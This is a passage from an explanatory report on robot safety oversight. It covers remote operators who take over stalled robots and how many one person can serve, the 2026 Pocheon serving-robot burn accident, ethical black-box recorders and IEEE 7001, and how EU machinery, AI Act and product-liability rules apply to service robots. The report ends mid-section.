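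This arrangement addresses balance most specifically in places where trained adults work, while the children at the show depend on the more general standard. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, criticises existing standards for overlooking dynamic stability and contact with untrained users. The new ISO 13482 should answer part of this criticism, since its draft has clauses on instability during travel, under load and after a collision, and on helping people notice a robot. But it has to cover desk-top companions and tray carriers as well as humanoids, and a rule that suits all of them may not specify when a walking robot should kneel and when it should lose power.

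Other efforts could narrow the gap. ISO has a working draft, ISO 25874, of safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that in August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety governance. Existing research could inform these standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, including how robots handle faults and falls, while far fewer dealt with standards.

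AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) points out that people who deploy two-legged robots have to bear the risk of injuries from falls themselves until suitable standards exist. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, although some countries' laws separately require machines to have a stop control. The new edition of ISO 13482 will also not apply to robots built before its publication, including the humanoids already performing in restaurants.

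## Remote operators who take over from the robot

A remote operator can finish the robot's task or move a stalled robot out of a doorway, whereas an emergency stop only ends a dangerous movement. The operator can also deal with failures that endanger nobody, such as when the robot mishears a question.

### The takeover loop

Takeover begins when the robot, or software monitoring it, detects trouble, calls a remote operator and gives them enough context to understand the situation. The operator acts, and control then returns to the robot.

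*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station* (Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2011) tested how well a robot gave directions with and without a remote operator. For six days, Robovie, a 120 cm humanoid on wheels, approached people at a Japanese railway station, greeted them and offered directions to 38 places. In some time slots it worked alone. In others, an operator took over when the software requested help, but did not follow the conversations otherwise. The robot correctly directed 29.9% of 77 visitors when it worked alone and 68.1% of 91 visitors when it could call the operator.

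The software called for help when, for example, a visitor twice failed to answer an offer of directions or said "That's not right". It could not call about a mistake it had not detected. Sometimes the speech recogniser registered a request that the visitor had not made, and the robot gave the wrong directions without calling for help. Recognition was correct only 21.3% of the time in the station, compared with over 90% in the laboratory. Speech recognition has improved greatly since, but a system still does not call for help when it assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

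Most of the remaining failures happened because visitors left before the operator took over. Shiomi and colleagues counted a visitor as needing the operator after ten seconds of silently looking at the robot, or after asking for directions twice, which happened 85 times. The software called the operator within ten seconds in 32 cases, within twenty seconds in 61 and before the visitor left in 72. It never called in the other 13. With a more sensitive trigger, the operator would have reached more visitors in time but wasted more attention on unnecessary calls. The software already made 23 calls when nobody needed help, roughly a quarter of the total.

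The connection can also lag or fail. Suppose the picture reaches the operator 0.2 seconds late and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to travel back. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second covers 20 centimetres in that time, and the operator's reaction time adds to that distance. If the link drops, the robot needs to be able to continue safely or stop by itself, and people in the room still need a physical stop control.

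*Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes how one operator looked after two booths at an aquarium in Osaka, where small tabletop robots asked visitors what they had liked and suggested a souvenir. If the operator did not step in within a time limit, the robots made the recommendation themselves. This fallback works for recommending souvenirs, but a robot holding a hot pan may have no safe way to continue without the operator.

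An operator who does connect may not understand what has happened so far. Each aquarium booth had two robots, and before a takeover they summarised the conversation by talking to each other in front of the visitor. For example, one said it was glad the visitor liked white tigers and asked the other to suggest something suitable. The operator also saw a table of the visitor's answers. But the shortest gap between finishing at one booth and requesting control of the other was nine seconds, and Sakai and colleagues suspected this was too little time to absorb the history. When a robot moves around, people outside the camera's view are also a problem. The station operator had six ceiling cameras, which few homes would have.

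The operator must also know whether they or the robot is in control, and the robot's software must track this too. At the station, the robot resumed control when the visitor left, while the aquarium operator handed control back by pressing a button. If control changes during a movement, the operator may assume that the robot is checking for people while its software is waiting for commands.

Giving the operator a narrow job can reduce this confusion. In the shopping mall system described by Glas, Kamei and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Public and Smart Spaces*, the operator usually told the robot only what it had failed to recognise, such as a customer's words or identity. The robot still planned its own speech, gestures and movements. The operator controlled it directly only in rare cases, such as an unexpected question or an obstacle missing from its map.

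### One operator, four robots

The station robot had a dedicated operator, who controlled it for 25% of the trial. Nobody was interacting with the robot for more than half of the trial, but while people were, the operator had control 57% of the time. Two robots in use at the same time would therefore have needed more than one operator, although the 25% figure might suggest that one person could run four.

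Researchers at ATR, the institute behind several of the early mall robots, spent years trying to increase the number of robots one person could operate. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2008) describes a system in which one person ran up to four robots, all talking to people. The operator controlled one robot while monitoring the others in the background. Listening was the main constraint, because a person can follow only one conversation properly at a time. The team therefore looked for ways to stop several robots from needing the operator at once. The system worked in laboratory trials based on real conversations.

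In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots* (2009), one operator effectively controlled four robots that moved around as well as talked. The operator had to fit slow navigation tasks around conversations that needed an immediate answer.

In *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots* (2012), Glas, Kanda and colleagues describe "proactive timing control", which automatically spaces out the robots' demands on the operator. Conversations tend to follow patterns, so a robot that asks "Where are you going?" will probably need help with the answer a few seconds later. If the operator is busy with another customer, the robot can make small talk first and ask the question later. The team found the system effective with four robots in simulations and a laboratory experiment.

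Spacing out the calls helps the operator, but it makes some customers wait. In *How many social robots can one operator control?* (2011), Zheng, Glas and colleagues therefore proposed customer satisfaction as a measure of the whole team's performance. They modelled the operator's work, calculated how many robots one person could handle, and simulated the service before trying it in a shopping mall. In *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation* (2013), Zheng, Glas and colleagues found that people tolerated a slow robot better when it entertained them by talking as it moved. This gives a supervisor more time, as long as people don't mind the talking.

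These experiments show that one trained person can run four conversational robots when the software manages the timing. The system was designed for four robots, so this is not a general limit. One person could run more robots if they handled more questions alone, but fewer if they needed steady steering. *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026) reports that driving several robots across different camera views was too demanding for a single operator in a warehouse test.

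### Why simultaneous calls break the average

The average time an operator spends on each conversation can be a misleading guide to how many robots one person can serve. At the aquarium, a conversation lasted about six minutes and occupied the operator for 81 seconds, which would suggest that one person could serve about four booths. Sakai and colleagues had only two, yet when both were occupied and the operator had finished at the first, the operator started the recommendation at the second in only 148 of 194 cases (76%). Some of the failures were network faults, and in others the operator could not start again soon enough.

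In a made-up but plausible example, each robot works alone for an average of 30 minutes between calls for help, and each call takes the operator an average of three minutes. Dividing 30 by 3 suggests that one operator can serve ten robots.

The table assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths vary, and that a robot waiting for help makes no further calls. The average wait includes calls the operator answers at once.

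| Robots | Operator's time spent on calls | Calls that find the operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 9% | 16 seconds |
| 3 | 27% | 18% | 35 seconds |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 1 minute 24 seconds |
| 10 | 79% | 73% | 5 minutes 12 seconds |

With ten robots, the operator is still free for about a fifth of the shift, but nearly three in four calls for help have to wait. The operator is free only when no robot needs help, so the free time doesn't shorten the wait when several robots call at once. If the deployer wants at least nine in ten calls answered immediately, the operator can serve only two robots.

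How long a robot can wait for an operator depends on the job. A robot that cannot find the right shelf for a book can stand still for five minutes, but many of the station's visitors would not wait twenty seconds. A robot blocking a fire exit should skip the queue.

Sharing operators makes it less likely that a robot calls when nobody is free. If two people jointly serve ten robots, about 22% of calls come when both are busy, compared with 35% when each person serves five robots separately. Sakai and colleagues suggest planning for shared operators with the Erlang C formula from telephone engineering. But all these calculations are unreliable when calls have a common cause, such as a full train arriving and making every robot in the station busy, or a faulty software update causing problems across the whole fleet in the same minute.

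*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, measured how often one robot needed help with each of four tasks and estimated that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. It warns that these averages don't limit how many robots could call for help at once or how long they could wait. It proposes staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help, but it did not test either idea on several robots.

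When calls pile up, someone has to choose which to answer first. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaled Autonomy* that people get worse at this choice as the number of robots grows. Their software learns from an operator's choices among a few robots, then picks the robot that the operator would probably choose from a larger group. This saves the operator's attention, but the software can also copy the operator's bad habits, such as favouring the robot that is easiest to fix.

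### NEO, a home robot with an operator by appointment

In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot that costs $20,000 or can be rented by subscription for $499 a month. According to The Robot Report, 1X said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For a chore NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it, which also helps the robot learn.

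In this arrangement, the owner decides beforehand when a person will take over, whereas the station robot called for help in the middle of a conversation. Appointments prevent most simultaneous calls, but an operator folding one family's laundry through a robot can't serve anyone else. If each household booked half an hour a day, an operator working 35 hours a week could serve ten homes. Their subscriptions would bring in about $5,000 a month, leaving little for the robots after 1X paid the operator. The service therefore makes commercial sense only if NEO soon needs much less help.

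The operator sees the home through the robot's cameras. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* summarises the protections 1X has described: the owner must approve remote control, the operator sees people only as blurred figures, and the owner can use an app to mark areas the operator must keep out of. Blurring people would still leave objects such as letters on a table or medicine beside a bed in view.

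Particle.news reports that 1X's early buyers must accept both remote control and data collection, while the technology blog Boxmining says owners can opt out of sharing data entirely. Both could be true if 1X offers the opt-out only to later customers, but a buyer would need to check the contract.

Independent reports on NEO have been less flattering than its launch. Joanna Stern tested the robot for The Wall Street Journal in 2025, and DroneXL (2025), drawing on her test, wrote that every chore still required a remote operator. In July 2026, 1X demonstrated new hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites Wired's finding that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some of the movements. On 25 October, the Russian magazine Computerra (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, described NEO as already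 on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual reality headset.

1X's *NEO Home Robot Order Today* offered pre-orders, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. In April, eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) still described shipping as due to begin that year. Notebookcheck reported that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile from an investor's research arm, says that the first consumer deployments have started. None of these accounts describes a paying customer living with the robot. In late 2026, NEO was on sale and deliveries may have begun, but there were no public figures for how much of its work it did without human help.

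### What each side would need to show

Supporters of remote help argue that it makes early deployment safer because a person can handle whatever the software would get wrong. The station trial shows clearly that an operator can make a robot more useful, but it provides much less evidence about safety. No dangerous situation arose with or without the operator, and visitors did not rate the robot as significantly safer when it had one.

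In the aquarium study, visitors were keener to buy the souvenir and more willing to recommend the robots when an operator had stepped in, but their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly. When an operator had trouble managing a conversation, the team switched that conversation to the autonomous condition, which may have made the operators look better than they were. To support a claim about safety, 1X would need to publish injuries and damage per hour of work, with and without an operator, including the times when the connection failed.

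The other argument for remote help is that it supplies training data. Boxmining quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." The experience of Shiomi and colleagues gives this some support. During their trial, they added directions to a vending machine a few metres away after visitors unexpectedly asked for them. But collecting data does not guarantee that the robot improves, and if operators keep doing the same share of the work, customers are paying for a remote cleaning service. The best evidence of improvement would be a steady fall in the share of each chore that operators perform, measured on the same chores in the same homes.

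A commentary in The Robot Report suggests selling NEO as a remotely operated robot, with workers controlling it in homes, hotels and elder care from miles away. This would answer the criticism that remote help hides how little the robot does by itself. 1X has been fairly open with buyers about its operators, so the criticism applies better to the industry's videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three were labelled as showing autonomous action, one was partly labelled and five did not indicate either way. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None of them indicated when a person was steering.

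A missing label does not prove that someone was at the controls. Critics would need to show that viewers or buyers thought the robot was acting alone when it wasn't. Such mistakes are possible. In *Encouraging classroom activities for children using avatar robots*, several operators took turns controlling one robot and shared notes to keep it consistent, and the children may not have noticed the changes. Shiomi and colleagues did not tell visitors about their operator either. They cite an experiment in which two-thirds of participants felt they were interacting with the robot itself even after learning that a person might be controlling it, and enjoyed it just as much. They take this as a sign that disclosure would have changed little, but it is equally a reason to disclose, since doing so would have done little harm.

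The privacy objection is stronger, because a stranger can look around the home even if every safeguard works. The owner can agree to that, but a guest, a cleaner or a teenage child may not know that anyone is connected. 1X could partly answer this with a signal on the robot that everyone in the room can understand, and with independent tests of whether the blurring and the forbidden areas work in cluttered rooms. Critics who claim that operators abuse their access would need evidence of breaches.

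There is little evidence on whether operators are too tired or too far away to do the job well. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024), a review from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found little information on people who control several robots. Sakai and colleagues did not measure their operators' fatigue. *The experience of a tele-operated avatar being touched* found that operators felt more discomfort when someone touched the robot they were controlling, which an employer might not expect.

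Working remotely can also benefit the operator. The same paper mentions a café where disabled people serve customers through robots, work that some of them could not do in person. Boxmining says that 1X's operators are vetted employees in the United States, which gives some reassurance about who they are but doesn't show how long they work. Critics would need to show that operators make more mistakes on longer shifts or with more robots, and companies could help settle the question by publishing shift lengths and the number of robots per operator. An operator with ten robots might technically satisfy a legal duty to provide human supervision while most of the robots' calls for help went unanswered for minutes.

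The Robot Report's commentary also recommends that companies protect operators' anonymity. This is reasonable, since an owner who dislikes how an operator folded the towels doesn't need to know the operator's name. But if the owner comes home to a broken vase, they need to know whether an operator or the software was moving the arm. 1X could give each operator a number that only the company can link to a name, and show the owner the number and the times of each session.

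## A burned child in South Korea and the record a robot should keep

Who or what was moving a robot matters far more when someone is hurt than when a vase is broken. On the afternoon of 14 November 2026, a young boy and a serving robot carrying hot soup collided in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. The soup spilled onto his arm and gave him second-degree burns. The accident became public in late November, when the boy's guardian took it to a television programme, which broadcast the restaurant's security footage.

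### What the footage can and cannot establish

The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) describes the robot carrying its load along a passage while the boy walked towards it. He looked back and kept walking without looking ahead. 민 (2026), in *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상*, describes the same footage slightly differently, with the robot coming closer while the boy was looking behind him and the two colliding as he turned to go on. The difference matters because a robot can more easily avoid a child who has paused in a passage than one who is walking into its path.

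The guardian is the only source for much of the rest, including the claims that the boy was not running or playing and that he was treated twice in a week. The guardian is in talks with the restaurant's insurer and is pursuing a criminal complaint. iNews24's *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어* (2026) quotes the guardian's view that the accident happened because the robot had no covers and did not carry the food lower. None of the three reports includes a reply from the restaurant or the robot's maker, and none names the maker.

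The guardian's complaint is mostly about the burn. A lid might have kept the soup in the bowl even if the robot had hit the boy just as hard. A lower tray would make the robot less likely to tip and would shorten the soup's fall, but would put hot food within a toddler's reach.

Viewers argued online about whether the guardian should have watched the boy more closely or the restaurant should have fitted safety devices. Neither side could know whether the robot had detected him. A security camera can show that a robot kept moving, but not whether its sensors missed the child, its software predicted that he would step aside, or it braked too late.

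### Ten seconds of an invented log

The log below is invented, and nobody has published any data from the Pocheon robot. In this example, the robot runs software version 4.2.1. Nine days before the accident, someone using the restaurant manager's account raised the speed limit from 0.6 to 0.8 metres per second and switched off a setting that slows the robot near people. A waiter sent the robot out 38 seconds before the collision, with 1.4 kg on the top tray.

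| Seconds before contact | Speed (m/s) | What the sensors detected | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 0.8 | Nobody within 5 m | Planned a straight path to table 12 |
| 5.0 | 0.8 | A person 3.9 m ahead, standing 0.3 m to the side of the path | Predicted that the person would stay there, and kept its path |
| 3.0 | 0.8 | The same person, 2.3 m ahead | Kept its speed, because slowing near people was off |
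| 0.6 | 0.8 | The person stepping into the path, 0.40 m ahead | Began to recalculate |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | The person 0.32 m ahead | Triggered a protective stop |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | The person 0.24 m ahead | Applied the brakes |
| 0 | 0.4 | Pressure on the bumper and a jolt to the top tray | Recorded a collision |

No stop command from staff appears in these ten seconds.

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, recommend testing each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. In the example, the robot needs 0.48 metres to stop, 0.16 before its brakes act and 0.32 after, but it has only 0.40 metres before it reaches the boy. At the old limit of 0.6 metres per second, it would have needed 0.30 metres and stopped about 10 centimetres short of him. The higher speed limit was therefore a cause of the collision, as was the prediction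 that the boy would stay where he was.

The log does not show who was using the manager's account, whether the maker had warned against that setting, or whether the soup had a lid. An investigator would need the manual, the training records and interviews with staff to find out.

### Dividing responsibility among maker, restaurant and staff

Those further facts determine how much each party contributed. The maker contributed to the accident if it sold a robot that predicts children's movements badly, or let customers switch off a safety setting without a warning. The restaurant contributed if its manager ignored a warning in order to serve meals faster. A waiter who was trained to put open soup on the bottom tray but put it on the top one would share responsibility, and so would a manager who saw this every day and said nothing.

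One party's account of an accident can leave out part of the cause. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a 2016 accident at a technology fair in Shenzhen, where a robot drove into a glass panel and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers said that a worker had pressed forward instead of reverse. The maker said that the robot's quality was not to blame, but also that its obstacle sensors had been off because its face cover was open. Having the sensors switch off when the cover is opened is a design choice, so the maker's explanation is a reason to examine the design as well as the worker's actions.

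Courts can divide responsibility without resolving such questions. In March 2024, a serving robot in a restaurant in the Chinese city of Chaozhou knocked down a running three-year-old and cut the child's brow. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it took enough care and that the guardian had also been careless, so it made the restaurant pay half of the losses. The People's Daily report on the case mentions no data from the robot and no finding about its maker. An engineer could not learn from the judgment whether the robot had detected the child.

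Engineers need that information to prevent the next accident, and Winfield and colleagues would keep the work of gathering it separate from assigning blame. They point to aviation, where authorities may not use information from a safety investigation to punish individuals, so that staff can speak openly. In Pocheon, a criminal complaint is already under way, and a waiter who fears prosecution has reason to say little about how the restaurant usually loads its trays.

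### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called this recorder an "ethical black box" because they thought it irresponsible to put robots among people without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) emphasises that it would also store the robot's internal states from before an accident, so that an investigator could find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

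The recorder receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot interfere with the robot's behaviour. For a humanoid like Pepper, Winfield and colleagues would store camera images, sound, joint positions, speech, battery level, network status, location and high-level decisions. Ideally, they would keep both the audio of a spoken command and the robot's transcript of it, so an investigator could tell whether the robot had misheard "stop" or had heard it correctly and carried on.

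*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. The standard requires each recorder to hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. It also has a field for each decision and the reason for it, which is especially useful for proactive robots because a robot that sets off on its own judgement has no command to record. In the Pocheon case, staff presumably sent the robot on its delivery, so a record of their command would explain why it was in the passage.

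However, the draft makes the decision field optional, along with the fields for sensors, movements and camera images. A recorder could therefore meet the requirements while storing little more than times and checksums. The draft also has no dedicated field for detected people, the planned path or the restaurant's settings, although makers can add their own fields.

The recorder also overwrites its oldest data when it is full. A robot that saves ten images a second at 50 kilobytes each would fill 64 gigabytes in about 36 hours of work, or less than four days in a restaurant that uses it for ten hours a day. The broadcast about the Pocheon accident came some 12 days after the collision. By then, a recorder like this one would have erased the images unless someone had copied them, so it should automatically lock the relevant minutes after an impact.

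### Staged accidents with witnesses and logs

Researchers in Bristol and Oxford tested how well such records work by staging accidents and having other people investigate them. They started online during the pandemic. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021), 22 people each played a neighbour who finds an older woman, Rose, on the floor of her flat beside her robot. A researcher narrated the story over drawings and also played the robot, which asked for help because it could not connect to the internet.

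Immediately afterwards, each participant described what had happened. Several did not recall the robot speaking or moving closer, even when the researcher prompted them. This supports recording a robot's speech and movement. But the participants had only heard about the movement from a narrator, and they might have remembered it better if a real robot had moved towards them.

In February 2024, the researchers staged a warehouse accident with volunteers and a real exoskeleton that supports the wearer's arms. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the scene. Paul, who wore the exoskeleton, quarrelled with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept lifting boxes unsupervised, and a box fell on his face.

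Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot in advance. Two investigators, led by an expert in accident investigation, arrived after the performance and knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and then examined the log, which held 12 measurements for every second.

The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because all the measurements dropped to zero when Paul fell. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected it on purpose. But a broken recorder could also have produced zeros, so the team now recommends a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is switched on and working. The investigators learned from interviews that Paul had ignored his manager's advice to take a break, which the log could not show.

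They could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which favoured Paul, but a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing his muscle signals. The log also had only one record per second, so it could have missed a quick shove. In the invented restaurant log, everything from the boy's step to the collision takes 0.6 seconds, and a recorder that saved data once a second would miss all of it 40% of the time.

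The investigators found the data hard to interpret and had no exoskeleton expert to help them. They thought they would have asked better questions if they had read the log before the interviews, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. The experiment staged only one accident, and no second team investigated it without the log, so it does not measure how much the recorder improved the result.

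### What IEEE 7001 asks for

A log helps investigators, but a diner with a child needs to know what the robot will do before anything goes wrong. IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, therefore sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 (none) to 5, for five groups of people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft version in *IEEE P7001*.

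| Group | Examples from the lower levels | Examples from the higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if...?" |
| Bystanders and the public | A robot that nobody could mistake for a person | Information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | A specification and evidence of testing | A simulation of the robot |
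| Accident investigators | A recording of the scene, then a log of sensor readings, commands and movements | A log in a standard format with decisions and reasons, and tools for displaying it |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment | Complete audit trails |

The highest level for investigators, which adds the display tools, would have helped the two people struggling with the exoskeleton data. But a robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a serving robot with a good manual and no recorder could comply, and its maker could advertise its compliance. Winfield and colleagues call it misleading to claim only that a robot complies, and want makers to report the level for each group.

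They leave the choice of level to a risk assessment. In their example of a hospital vacuum cleaner, the log must include the machine's decisions but need not include its reasons, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a robot that decides for itself when to approach someone should record its reasons too.

### Bystanders in the recording

A recording detailed enough to explain a collision may also include the faces and conversations of people at nearby tables. The vacuum cleaner's log avoids this by holding no personal data. A serving robot could store "person, 3.9 metres ahead" without a picture, but an investigator could not check whether the software had mistaken a child for a chair. A reasonable compromise would be to overwrite images within minutes and keep only the half minute around an impact. Most records of near misses would be lost, although they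 can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

The draft standard for the black box allows it to record both camera images and sound. Sound seems harder to justify on a robot that takes no spoken commands, since the recording would include diners' conversations and explain little about a collision.

### Reasons that nobody can read

If a robot follows written rules, its log can record the rule that made it keep going. A neural network turns sensor readings into a prediction through a very large number of calculations, and a log entry such as "person will stay, 93%" does not show why the network calculated such a high probability. Winfield and colleagues accept that these networks are a challenge for the standard. They also note that system-generated explanations may contain errors, and that explanations can make people too confident in a system.

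An investigator can still learn a lot without a readable reason for the robot's action. If the recorder has saved the sensor data and the software version, she can run the same software on the same data and change one thing at a time. If the software slows the robot for a taller figure in the same place, the boy's height probably mattered. This test requires raw data that privacy rules might remove, and the maker has to keep old versions of its software. It also cannot show exactly how the boy would have reacted to a robot that slowed down.

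### Who holds the log

An injured customer can film the aftermath but usually has no access to the robot's data. Winfield and colleagues observed in 2020 that a family would depend entirely on the maker's goodwill for it. In October 2026, People's Daily quoted the law professor Zheng Fei as saying that companies hold the logs and core technical data, so victims have trouble proving what caused an accident or who was at fault.

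A log is also weaker evidence if its owner can edit it. The draft standard protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against a company that changes a record, because the company can calculate a new checksum to match. Sending a digital fingerprint of each record to an independent body as soon as the record is made would make later changes detectable without giving that body any images.

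Deployers that receive their robots' data are in a better position than customers. On 28 September 2026, a patrol robot in Goyang, in the same province as Pocheon, hit a folding table and knocked about 20 plant pots to the ground. Three days later, 김 (2026) reported in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'* that the robot had failed to recognise the lower part of the table as an obstacle. The robot's video goes to the local police station, and the police planned to pay for the damage through insurance. 김 does not explain how anyone established the cause, but the public got an explanation, which the reports from Pocheon do not provide.

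China has begun to address access to evidence. In September 2026, its Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes under which people can ask a court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves. Since May, the city of Hangzhou has encouraged companies to give robots identification codes and trace their production, sale, maintenance and disposal. These records could show who last serviced a robot, but not what the robot detected before a collision.

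Zheng also suggests adjusting the burden of proof when companies hold most of the evidence. If a court could count a missing log against the company that should have kept it, makers and restaurants would have a reason to save the data before the recorder overwrote it.

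## European law on oversight, stopping and liability

The European Union has adopted a rule much like the one Zheng suggests. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires courts to presume a product was defective if the company facing the claim fails to disclose relevant evidence. Two other European laws apply before any harm occurs. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machine design, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose.

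A hypothetical robot can show how the three laws fit together. A French company makes a 70 kg wheeled robot that guides visitors in hospital lobbies and has one arm for pointing. A language model interprets the camera images, identifies visitors who seem lost, decides whether to approach them and writes what the robot says. A separate program detects people in the robot's path and applies the brakes. A guard in the control room can watch the robot on a tablet. The company sells the first one to a public hospital in March 2027.

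| Rule | What it could mean for the guide | Date, as the law stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling visitors that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injuries that a defect causes | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Safe design, stopping and supervision | From 20 January 2027 |
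| AI Act, Article 14, for uses on the high-risk list | Human oversight | From 2 December 2027 |
| Similar oversight rules for high-risk AI in machinery | Human oversight | By 2 August 2028 |

### A machine that may start by itself

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. The guide counts as machinery because it is a powered assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, built for a specific application. Some other service robots fall outside the regulation. It exempts equipment made specifically for fairgrounds, as well as household appliances covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, which probably include robot vacuum cleaners.

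Normally a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control. In automatic mode, it may start on its own as long as this creates no hazard, so the guide may set off towards a visitor who has not called it. Under the regulation, a machine must also not "start unexpectedly", and a visitor who has not called the guide does not expect it to approach. A maker would presumably argue that "unexpectedly" refers to starts that the designers did not plan. A mobile machine has to give the usual warning signal before starting only if it is about to reverse, so the guide could roll forward without a light or a beep.

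Stricter rules apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. If the guide's space is the lobby and two corridors, it must refuse to accompany a visitor to the car park. The Shanghai cleaning robot that left its shop would have broken this rule if the street was outside its defined space. The limit on tasks is weaker because it depends heavily on the maker's wording. If the maker defines the task as "assisting visitors" instead of "leading visitors to clinics", the robot may carry bags and do almost anything else that helps a visitor.

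People must also be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times. Every machine must be designed so that neither its own learning nor its operators can change settings in a way that could create a hazard. The guide could learn which greeting works best, but not to stop closer and closer to people on crutches. If it was dangerous to switch off the restaurant robot's slowing near people, as in the invented log, its maker would have had to prevent anyone from doing so.

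The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean any behaviour that a system learned from data, or only behaviour that continues to change after the sale. The requirement to assess hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" during its life favours the second reading. Under that reading, a maker that stops the guide's learning before delivery could argue that the limits on task and movement space do not apply, even if it sends the guide a new model every month.

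### Stopping, supervising and explaining

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop that people can identify, see and reach quickly, unless it would not reduce the risk. The stop must end the danger as fast as possible without creating further risks, and it may trigger a protective movement, so a walking robot could kneel. But the section on stop controls does not apply to a machine's travel. The guide robot's arm therefore needs an emergency stop, while its wheels come under separate braking rules, most of which assume a driver. A sensible maker would fit one button that stops both, though the regulation does not require that visitors be able to use it.

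An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect any person, domestic animal or obstacle nearby that could create a risk. A hospital cannot fence off its lobby, so the guide robot needs sensors, and visitors depend mainly on them while it is moving.

The guard's tablet provides what the regulation calls a supervisory function. This function must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert the guard to danger. The guard may use it only to start the guide, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area, directly or on camera. The guide must not operate when the function is off. This rule applies only "where relevant", however, and the regulation defines supervision as "non permanent". It does not limit how many robots one guard may supervise or how long the guard may take to respond. Someone who steers the guide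 remotely, as 1X's employees steer NEO, counts as a driver, not a supervisor. The robot must then stop automatically if the driver loses control or if the control signal is missing for too long.

A self-evolving machine must also, where relevant, respond to people appropriately and explain what it is going to do and why. The explanation is required only for "operators", meaning those who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. This includes the guard but not the visitor, so the rule gives the visitor no right to an explanation, even though she has the most reason to ask why the guide is coming towards her.

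A self-evolving machine whose safety depends on software must record data on its safety decisions. The maker must ensure that this data is kept for a year, only so that the maker can prove to a national authority that the machine complies. The record would show why the guide braked or failed to brake, but it would not have to show why the guide chose that visitor.

### What Article 14 requires

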